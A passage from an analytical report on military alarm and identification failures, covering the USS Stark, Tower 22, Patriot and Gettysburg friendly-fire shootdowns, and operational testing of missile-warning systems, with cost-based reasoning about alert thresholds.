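If the SLQ-32 recognised an Exocet and displayed the symbol, the operator missed it, probably partly because the sound was silenced. If the system never recognised the missiles, the alarm would not have sounded even with the sound on.

Neither operator saw a missile warning. Electronic-warfare specialists told the Naval Institute that the warning symbol is extremely hard to mistake, which suggests that either it never appeared or nobody was looking. The receiver's threat library included the Exocet, but its software may have been flawed or out of date, a problem the Navy had admitted. The pilot may also have jammed the receiver.

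Navy Matters offers a third possibility, that the receiver detected the missile but either the machine or the operator misidentified it. The attacking Mirage could track a target while its radar continued to scan, so it could attack without producing the steady signal the crew expected. The brief lock-on at about 21:08 was therefore probably the first missile's own radar, which the operator took for the aircraft's. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from a timeline in which the exact minutes are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* reports that a joint US-Iraqi investigation attributed the signal to the aircraft.

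Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed the equipment, writing in a letter that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a Navy trial gave it some support. Three days before the attack, a frigate of the same class faced drones imitating Exocets off Puerto Rico. An unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test* said that the Phalanx gun's radar failed to detect the drones, while the ship's other sensors tracked them. The Naval Institute adds that the frigate sometimes lost the track. The trial therefore casts more doubt on the gun than on the receiver with the silenced alarm.

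Even a loud and accurate missile alarm might have come too late. The second lock-on came about a minute before the first hit, and a sailor took about 45 seconds to go outside and arm the decoy launchers. According to Navy Matters, the crew still had time to switch the Phalanx to automatic. But the missiles arrived near the edge of the gun's field of fire, the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it for practice since 22 March. The timeline is too imprecise to show whether an alarm would have come in time, because Sharp's team had to move some recorded times by a minute to make the sources agree.

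The silenced alarm may well have deprived the crew of a warning, but nobody has shown that it caused the disaster. Moncrief had already declined to warn the aircraft, and everyone had missed its turn, before the aircraft fired a missile.

### Why the watch waited

The crew had reason to expect another flight that posed no danger to American ships. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American. Crews on the American radar planes referred to the aircraft as "strike support" rather than hostile. Moncrief and others assumed this aircraft would pass no closer than 11 miles, and the watch was preparing to collect data for the report a ship had to file after warning an aircraft.

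But 330 missions are too few to rule out a serious risk. If each one had a 1-in-300 chance of ending in an attack on an American ship, the chance of no attack in 330 missions would still be about one in three. Under the expected-cost rule, a 1-in-300 chance justifies any precaution whose burden is less than about 1/300 of the harm it could prevent. A radio call easily meets that test because it takes a minute and leads to some paperwork. Shooting at the aircraft could have killed a pilot who meant no harm to the ship, and Moncrief delayed the radio call as though it carried a similar risk.

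Investigators and participants disagree about how much the command climate contributed to the missed attack on the Stark. In an interview reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), Brindel recalled that a US warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner in about 1985, and that senior officials had cited the case to urge extreme restraint. Reporters could not immediately confirm the incident. The Naval Institute also says that commanders worried mostly about mines and political embarrassment. It accepts that Brindel had the authority to act earlier, but argues that having the authority did not mean he was expected to use it.

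Sharp blamed the ship. The ship's written orders read, on attacks against US forces, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Briefers had told the captain that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, and the day before the attack he heard about recent Iraqi flights of the same kind. Sharp concluded that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". The finding that directly supports this is that Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness, called yellow, while Moncrief and others on watch believed it was at white.

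Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the US force in the Gulf, blamed a young lieutenant "who didn't want to make waves", according to MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* (2026). Bernsen was not a neutral judge of whether the fault lay lower in the chain of command, because his headquarters had helped shape the command climate.

The best evidence against blaming the climate alone is how another ship in the same force, the destroyer USS Coontz, responded when an Iraqi Mirage approached it three days earlier. When the Mirage was 39 miles away, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The Stark's petty officer asked to call the aircraft approaching his ship at 43 miles, but the Stark did not make its first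 call until the aircraft was about 12 miles away.

The Coontz case alone doesn't show that the radio call prevented an attack, because the pilot may never have intended one. A call might not have stopped the Stark's attacker. Bernsen said that Iraqi crews fired at radar contacts without identifying them, and a pilot could ignore a radio message. The Naval Institute thinks the attacker could not have ignored the Stark's fire-control radar locking on to the aircraft, but the crew achieved a lock only in the last minute.

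### Four minutes at Tower 22

Tower 22 housed about 350 American troops near the borders of Syria and Iraq. The fullest public account of the Army's investigation is a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army withheld more than half of its report, which is more than 4,500 pages long.

Just after 4:00 a.m., Tower 22 received an intelligence report that a social media channel linked to local militias had mentioned plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the team was following an American drone as it returned from a surveillance flight. About a minute later, the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team and the base's powerful surveillance camera kept following the American drone, and nobody ordered the base to take cover. At 5:35 people heard a whirring like a lawn mower, and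 then the attacking drone exploded in the living quarters, killing three people and wounding more than 70.

The article says the screen "pinged", which may mean that it made a sound or only that a mark appeared. Either way, the signal carried little information, because the base's radars did not classify objects as drones. Team members told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they took to be birds or too far away to matter. The published findings don't make clear whether either was the attacking drone.

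Early reports attributed the failure at Tower 22 to the sensors. The Intercept (2024) cited a preliminary finding that the base never detected the drone, and an official quoted by UAS Vision thought it might have flown too low for the radar. The later investigation found that the radar had shown an unidentified object and blamed the team for failing "to interrogate or assess" the object, though the system had given them only a weak alert.

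The Army found problems well beyond the operators' attention:

- **Fatigue:** The night crew worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". The Army later cut the shifts to eight hours.
- **Manning:** An enlisted leader, not an officer, ran the night shift, although the Army considered night the likeliest time for an attack. The crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".
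- **Leadership:** Roles were confused, battle drills were inadequate, and the base's leaders had not appreciated how likely an attack was.
- **Equipment:** The base had only electronic systems for disabling drones or diverting them. Four months earlier, higher headquarters had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down. It also refused a radar that could detect them better.

The refusals complicate the criticism of the base's leaders, since the headquarters above them had also judged the risk to be low. An unnamed airman who served there in 2023 told The Intercept that one radar was broken 80% of the time, but this is one person's account of an earlier period.

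Tower 22 is not a documented case of the cry-wolf effect that appears in experiments. The crew's readiness to see birds suggests that birds were a familiar sight on the radar, but the published account doesn't establish that birds had set off so many false alarms that the crew stopped responding. It gives no count of false radar contacts or of earlier orders to take cover, and nobody in it attributes the crew's inaction to past false alarms. It does describe real drones near the base in the preceding months, one of which came down outside the perimeter, and the trouble troops had detecting the smaller ones.

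The evidence that the crew was reluctant to raise the alarm concerns its authority to do so. A crew that doubts its right to wake 350 people will want to be sure of the threat first, and this radar could not provide that certainty. The crew could have checked quickly with the camera without asking permission or disturbing anyone, but the camera was following the landing. Troops told investigators that watching the landing may have distracted them, and Stars and Stripes raises the possibility that the attackers timed the strike to coincide with it. If so, they exploited a predictable gap in the crew's attention, which is easier than deceiving a radar.

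### A silenced alarm and a weak one

Both crews overlooked something that a sensor had picked up, but the two failures would have needed different remedies. On the Stark, the software could distinguish missile radars from others and sound an alarm when it detected one, but someone had turned the alarm off because it sounded too often. At Tower 22, the radar marked an object without classifying it, so the operators had to work out what it was.

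A more selective alarm, or a graded one with a quieter tone for doubtful signals, would have been better for the Stark than one that could not be silenced. Making the alarm impossible to silence would have made it noticeable again, but would also have brought back the interruptions that led the operator to silence it. At Tower 22, a louder ping would have sounded for every bird as well as the drone. The base needed a sensor that could tell them apart, which is roughly what it had asked for, or a person whose only job was to check unknown objects while the others watched the landing.

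The two failures also differ in what the rest of the crew can notice. A silenced alarm sounds the same as one that has detected nothing, so the Stark needed a light showing that the sound was off, or a second alarm at Moncrief's station. Everyone in the room can see a weak alert, so each person can assume that someone else has checked it. The confusion over roles at Tower 22 would have made that assumption more likely, and a brighter mark would not have prevented it.

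### What the quiet nights would add

Investigators work backwards from a disaster to its causes and rarely examine the watches on which crews did the same things and nothing happened. Suppose operators in the Gulf silenced the missile alarm on nine watches out of ten. If an attack came on a random watch, there would be a 90% chance that the alarm was silenced, even if the sound made no difference. To estimate the danger of silencing it, the Navy would have to know how common the practice was and how crews with the sound on had performed against similar attacks.

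The same gap affects the judgement that an object was a bird. Suppose a base's radar shows 30 ambiguous objects a night, and the crew dismisses all of them for 100 nights. If one is an attack drone, the crew has been right 2,999 times out of 3,000, but an investigation will describe only the exception. An investigator who knows which object exploded can easily forget that the crew needed a rule for all 3,000. The crew's record still wouldn't justify ignoring the objects. Checking each one with a camera for 20 seconds would take ten minutes a night, which is worthwhile for a chance to save lives, but ordering the whole base to take cover 30 times a night would be absurd.

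Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. MiGFlug calls a radar lock unambiguous, yet nearly 40 years later, writers still disagree about whether the last lock came from the aircraft or the missile. A list of the Stark's warnings leaves out the false surface contact, the radio traffic and the hundreds of earlier flights that had ended without an attack on an American ship. This doesn't excuse every decision, because at least one person, the petty officer who asked to warn the aircraft, saw the need at the time.

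Public explanations of the Stark attack changed within months. In the articles that Time reprinted, the defence secretary called it a "sneak attack" in May 1987, and by October the Navy described a "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities. Much of that change came from new facts, such as the early tracking by the radar plane. Hindsight may also have contributed, but there is no way to tell from the articles how much.

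Witnesses also had reasons to shape their accounts. Sharp named four officers, including Brindel and Moncrief, as parties to the investigation. On their lawyers' advice, the four declined to speak to the House Armed Services Committee's staff, who interviewed only enlisted sailors. Sharp recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but both received reprimands instead. The operator who had silenced the alarm explained his decision after 37 shipmates had died. His complaint about the alarm may be true, but a log of its false alarms would be better evidence.

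The two investigations disagreed about whether the crew could have prevented the first hit. *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without it taking a hit. The House committee thought that earlier action could have reduced the chance of a hit but not eliminated it. Both conclusions depend on more than the missile alarm. An alert about the aircraft's turn at 21:05 would have given Moncrief four minutes' warning, while an alert triggered by the missile's radar might have given him less than a minute.

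## Investigations of friendly and civilian aircraft shot down as threats

The crews at Tower 22 and aboard USS Stark did too little about real threats, but other crews have fired on friendly or civilian aircraft they mistook for threats. A false alarm in a weapon system can lead to deaths as well as distract the crew, and the danger depends on how close the alert brings the crew to firing.

The 1991 Gulf War produced both harmless and dangerous false alarms. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false warnings of Iraqi missile attacks, mostly after satellites detected heat from something other than a missile. After one warning, the 250 members of an Army hospital unit sat in masks and chemical suits for two hours. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, also detected 20 targets that did not exist. It was firing automatically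 and launched 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets, depending on the count. Stray signals from other American equipment had interfered with the radar. Engineers changed the software and shielded the radars, and Patriot units began letting operators decide when to fire. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, Patriot operation was largely automatic again.

### The Tornado that appeared as a missile

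At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an IFF signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, were very broad because they covered the many types in the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

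The symbol also gave the crew authority to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains that Patriot's role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so when the computer classified an aircraft as one, they could fire at it immediately.

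Several safeguards could have saved the Tornado, and the inquiry found a problem with each.

| Safeguard | Problem |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| Unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Flight path | The criteria for a missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States |
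| Safe route home | The published route did not take account of the Patriot batteries' positions |
| Time to reconsider | The crew had about a minute, and their training taught them to fire early |

The unencrypted codes might not have helped if the fault had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered an IFF signal at any point in its mission. The navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedures for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew about the fault, so a missing warning would have contributed to the aircraft being mistaken for a threat on the ground.

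The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is less clear how long they could have waited. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), the psychologist John Hawley, who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds, not a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the basis for its figure. A minute might have been enough to reach the neighbouring battery that relayed the crew's messages to headquarters, but in 10 seconds they could have done little more than read the symbol and note the lack of an IFF reply.

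US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes, because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

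### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready" (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's account, it had searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the aircraft instead.

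The second look added a human decision, but the command that prepared the weapon also fired it. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the board knew by then what the interceptor would hit.

The false track probably came from the Patriot radars themselves. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. A copy of an NBC News report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that two batteries had told the command post about an incoming missile. If interference between radars produced the track, the second report was much weaker confirmation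 than an independent report would have been. Sorkin and Woods's model allows for correlated errors of this kind.

The cause remains somewhat uncertain. According to the Central Command summary quoted in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, which differs slightly from Hawley's account. The Defense Science Board warns that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

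In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

### What the investigators concluded about trust

Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 82% of the targets were real threats. That share is higher than for most of the imperfect alarms in the laboratory experiments, and more than 150 times the share of real alerts in the ship example. The record was still unacceptable for a system that fired on its own classifications, because the two errors killed three people.

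The Defense Science Board attributed much of the problem to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there may have been millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown.

The same ratio weakens IFF as evidence. If IFF failed on 1% of friendly sorties, there would be about 40 friendly aircraft giving no IFF response for every enemy missile, and the system would have to tell them apart by how they fly. The actual failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board says that encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" and had done so in many earlier exercises. Flight path was also poor evidence because the criteria for classifying an object as a missile were broad.

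All the investigators criticised how crews had learned to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, and that the training did not focus on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic design suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

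Hawley adds that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not include this finding in the crews' training. Crews practised what the Army's own board called "rote drills", which taught them to carry out an engagement smoothly but not when to doubt it. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

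A Patriot crew that has never knowingly seen a false alarm has had no reason to distrust its alarms, and it may fire in response to the first false one. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore real ones.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came after the order. The restriction resembled the silencing of the Stark's alarm, but on a much larger scale.

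The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classification and added oversight of decisions to fire, but it did not substantially lengthen crew training. It also built new software to correct many of the problems of 2003, but Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" when a unit tested it. Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and so had a stake in this explanation. The Defense Science Board, which had no such history, reached similar conclusions about automation and operator control.

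### What USS Gettysburg's crew saw

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As the carrier's jets returned, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

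The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. In the ship's combat information centre, the returning jets appeared as "unknown" rather than friendly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings on several faults that made them harder to identify:

- The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing out-of-date information.
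- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. It had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were returning, and nobody told the new operators about the IFF fault. Air Force Times adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. An unknown contact approaching during a missile attack would look hostile to anyone who believed this. The crew identified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile.

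This was over-reliance, as the term is used for alarms. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A working IFF would normally have marked the jets as friendly, so the operators took the missing mark as a sign that the jets were not friendly, when the fault had caused it. The published accounts do not establish whether the ship's software suggested that the jets were missiles, or what alert, if any, prompted the decision to fire.

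The strike group was also slow to correct the error. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a legal officer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes, the officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The investigation held the Gettysburg's captain responsible. It found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the ship, that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and that the team could not help him regain it. It also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators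 faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more of the blame on people. It cites a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF. But a Navy official told reporters, including The War Zone, that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing the Aegis combat system. That spending suggests that the equipment was also at fault.

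### USS Vincennes and the shootdowns of 2026

Just over a year after the Stark incident, the crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, during a confrontation with Iranian speedboats, they mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* attributes much of the confusion to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away, without alerting the crew. The official investigation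 emphasised human error, including stress.

Much less is known about the latest cases. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down an F-16, whose pilot ejected and was in good condition two days later. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area, and was still investigating. The Pentagon now uses that phrase for any case in which friendly units engage American or allied forces, so it does not identify a cause. It is not yet established whether a faulty alert, a failed identification or a human misjudgment led to either incident.

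### The cost of an alert that invites fire

In the ship example, a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost 1,000. Those figures treat a false alarm as an interruption. If the crew sometimes fires on false alarms, the designer has to add the harm that results:

cost of a false alarm = cost of the interruption + (share of false alarms that the crew fires on × harm done by firing)

If shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as missing a missile, and the crew fires on one false alarm in 1,000, the harm assigned to each false alarm doubles to 2 units. The threshold formula then raises the setting from 1 to about 1.35. This cuts alerts in a four-hour watch from 319 to about 180, but the machine catches 74% of threats instead of 84%.

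Even with the higher threshold, the crew would shoot down a harmless aircraft about once a day. If the crew fired on one false alarm in 100, the formula would raise the threshold to about 2.2. The machine would then catch only 42% of threats, and the crew would still shoot down more than one harmless aircraft a day. No navy would accept either result. Raising the threshold makes the machine miss more threats without solving the problem, so the designer has to make a false alarm far less likely to lead to a shot.

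One way is to give firing its own threshold, higher than the 0.1% probability at which a horn can reasonably sound. The same rule would set it, but using the harm from a mistaken shot. In 1991 an Iraqi missile that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. If we count only deaths and assume that an interceptor would certainly stop such a missile, a crew that might instead kill the two people in a Tornado aircraft should fire if the probability of a missile is above 2/(2 + 28), or about 7%. On the same assumptions, a crew that might either kill 290 people in an airliner or lose 37 sailors, as the USS Stark did, should be at least 89% sure of the threat before firing.

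These figures are crude because they leave out the laws of war, the risk of escalation and the chance that something else will stop the attack. But they are enough to show that a display should not use the same symbol to get a crew's attention and to indicate that they may fire. The Patriot display used one symbol for both when it showed the Tornado as an incoming missile.

Time pressure makes this separation harder to maintain. A crew with 20 minutes can check whether an alert is correct, but a crew with less than a minute may have to act on the alert alone. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have been fatal if the symbol had been right. A display could help by showing the last moment at which firing would still work, so that the crew knew how long they could keep checking. The investigations do not show whether crews would use that time well.

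Crowded displays can slow operators down and make them miss changes. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues had 29 people follow up to six hostile symbols on a simplified radar screen. With hundreds of friendly symbols added, participants took 1.14 seconds to report that a hostile had entered or left an area, compared with 0.72 seconds on a clear screen. They noticed 80% of the moments when a hostile briefly vanished or reappeared, down from 96%. Everyone did the clear-screen trials first in each session, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, although practice should have improved the later results. The participants only had to find symbols that the software had already labelled correctly, whereas a crew that doubts the labels must also check them.

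### Did identification and training matter more than the alert?

Many of the official findings support the view that alert design was secondary. The British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's destruction. The Navy's summary of the Gettysburg shootdown is almost entirely about training and teamwork. The Vincennes crew misread correct data. On this view, a navy or army should repair its IFF and train its crews rather than change its alarms.

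Identification was probably the most important failure in the Tornado case. But the missile criteria were also, in effect, an alarm threshold, and the inquiry found that they should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Someone had set the system to catch every kind of anti-radiation missile in the world and had accepted the resulting false alarms.

The argument is weaker for the F/A-18. A ballistic missile does not answer an IFF signal, so a lack of reply could not have exposed the false track. Better training might have taught the officer what "ready" would do in automatic mode. A "ready" command that only prepared the system, without firing a missile, would have protected even an officer who forgot that training.

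Hawley reviewed 20 years of Patriot assessments and found that developers commonly dismissed difficulties with the system as training issues to be dealt with later, and that most of these were never dealt with. *Machine Failing* similarly argues that, in procurement, crews often tried a system only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign, so they had to work around its faults. The study argues for one theory of accidents and chose its cases to test that theory, but its account of Patriot agrees with Hawley's and draws partly on it.

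The public evidence on the Gettysburg points mainly to problems with identification and training. More time with the strike group might have taught the crew where the returning jets would be, and a proper handover would have told them that IFF was unreliable. But a tired person may forget to mention a fault during a handover, so the console could have shown a permanent warning that IFF was degraded. It could also have marked each unknown contact to show whether it had failed to answer a working system or whether the system could not be trusted. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended something similar for the Tornado, a cockpit warning for any IFF failure.

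Such a warning would sometimes be false, and the Gettysburg's IFF failed so often that the crew might have learned to ignore the warning. But a false warning makes a crew check a contact by other means, which is less harmful than an unreported fault that can make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy.

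## Operational tests and reports from units

An accident investigation describes one event that went badly wrong. Operational testers choose the crews, equipment and simulated threats in advance, so they can count ordinary errors as well as disastrous ones. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses whether major weapons are ready for combat before they enter mass production, and publishes short summaries of its findings every year. In these, DOT&E is sometimes blunt about faults, but it rarely gives a false-alarm rate and puts most such figures in classified reports.

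### What a test counts

| Measure | How testers calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Threats that trigger an alert, divided by threats presented | Alerts given when there is no threat |
| False alarms per hour | Alerts without a threat, divided by hours of operation | How rare real threats are |
| Response time | Time for the machine to give an alert, plus time for the crew to react | Alerts that the crew never acts on |
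| Workload rating | Operators' answers to a survey | What the operators actually did |

Suppose a helicopter's warning system detects 95% of missiles and gives one false alarm in 20 flight hours. A pilot who flies two hours a day would hear a false alarm about every ten days, which is too seldom to overload their attention. But the base rate matters here, as it does on the ship. If an enemy fires a missile at the helicopter only once in 5,000 flight hours, the system will give 250 false alarms in that time, and about 1 alert in 264 will be real.

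A test, like a laboratory experiment, can greatly overstate the share of alerts that are real. If testers simulate 40 missiles in 20 hours, the same system will give about 38 true alerts and one false one.

It also takes many hours to show that a false-alarm rate is low. According to NIST (2020), the US standards agency, testers of radiation detectors need about 60 hours without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 20 hours, assuming false alarms occur at random. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 95 hours. The Navy collected such hours for a helicopter missile-warning system by running false-alert tests during a deployment to and from Yuma, Arizona, according to DOT&E's *Department of the Navy Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (DoN LAIRCM)*. Nobody fires missiles at helicopters on such a trip, so any missile alert is false. DOT&E did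 not publish the number of false alerts.

In some of the "false alarms" in test reports, equipment wrongly reports a fault in itself rather than a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* mentions many of these built-in-test false alarms in the fighter's new warning and jamming equipment.

### The missile warning that the Army withdrew

The Common Missile Warning System is the clearest public case of a military withdrawing an alerting system over false alarms. It detects missiles approaching Army aircraft and automatically releases flares to draw them away. In fiscal year 2005, the Army sent 68 aircraft with the system to the Central Command region, which includes Iraq and Afghanistan. It then stopped using the system there because of a high false-alarm rate, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*.

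The Army allowed crews to use it again after extra training, which DOT&E doesn't describe, and monitored its performance closely. Training might have taught crews how to respond to false alarms, but it couldn't have made the sensors better at recognising missiles, so the Army and the manufacturer also hurried to change the software. The new version covered fewer threats, chosen for the current wars.

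A year later, DOT&E found that the fielded system had significant advantages over the older sensor in Iraq and Afghanistan but "substantial effectiveness limitations" elsewhere. The Army had tailored its alarm to the local enemy. The British inquiry thought Patriot's missile criteria should have been tailored in the same way. But a unit that takes the same software to another war might not get a warning. A radar-warning receiver on special-operations helicopters gave false alarms because some harmless radar signals resembled hostile ones. DOT&E proposed tailoring this system too, with a separate signal library for each region, which would reduce the confusion if someone loaded the right library.

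The Army's decision shows that an organisation may withdraw a potentially life-saving alarm when it is wrong too often, much as the trawler's crew did with their flood alarm. It doesn't show how many false alarms are too many, because neither the false-alarm rate nor any measurement of the crews' responses is public. Distraction may not have been the main concern, since a false alarm could also waste flares that the crew might need later.

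### Jamming first and alerting later

A newer system for Army helicopters handles uncertain detections in two stages. According to DOT&E, when the warning sensors detect a probable missile, a laser turns towards it and begins jamming while the computer keeps evaluating the detection. If the computer classifies the detection as a real missile, the system alerts the crew with a sound and a display, and releases flares.

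A needless burst of laser jamming does little harm, while a needless alert distracts the pilots and a needless release uses up flares. The system therefore has a lower threshold for jamming than for alerts or flares, as the expected-cost rule recommends. Pilots learn of a real missile slightly later, but by then the laser is already jamming it. Testers flew the system over forest, mountains, snow, coasts and cities, and found it effective against shoulder-fired missiles. DOT&E doesn't report how many probable missiles the computer rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how many interruptions the second stage prevents.

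The Navy added small-arms and rocket warnings to an existing missile-warning system, the AN/AAR-47. Frequent warnings about rifle fire could distract a crew from a rarer warning about a missile. The software gives missiles priority because they are more lethal, and DOT&E rated this feature satisfactory. DOT&E also reported that the false-alarm rate for hostile fire was "below the classified requirement". Because the requirement is classified, outsiders cannot tell how strict it was.

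### How testers judge the crew's workload

Surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But operators' opinions can be a poor indicator of how they behave, as they were for the sonar operators who worked through the night.

Timing the crew gives firmer evidence. In tests of a radar-warning receiver on Apache helicopters, DOT&E added the time the receiver took to identify a threat to the time the crew took to react. The total was consistent across missions. It measures the machine and the crew together, as Sorkin and Woods's model implies testers should. The times are classified.

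The most specific public findings about attention concern where controls are placed and how faults appear. On the Navy's CH-53E helicopter, pilots had to look inside the cockpit at critical moments to use the warning system's control unit. On the Army's Black Hawk, pilots had trouble reaching the jammer's controls, a problem that, like the one on the CH-53E, would not show up in a false-alarm rate.

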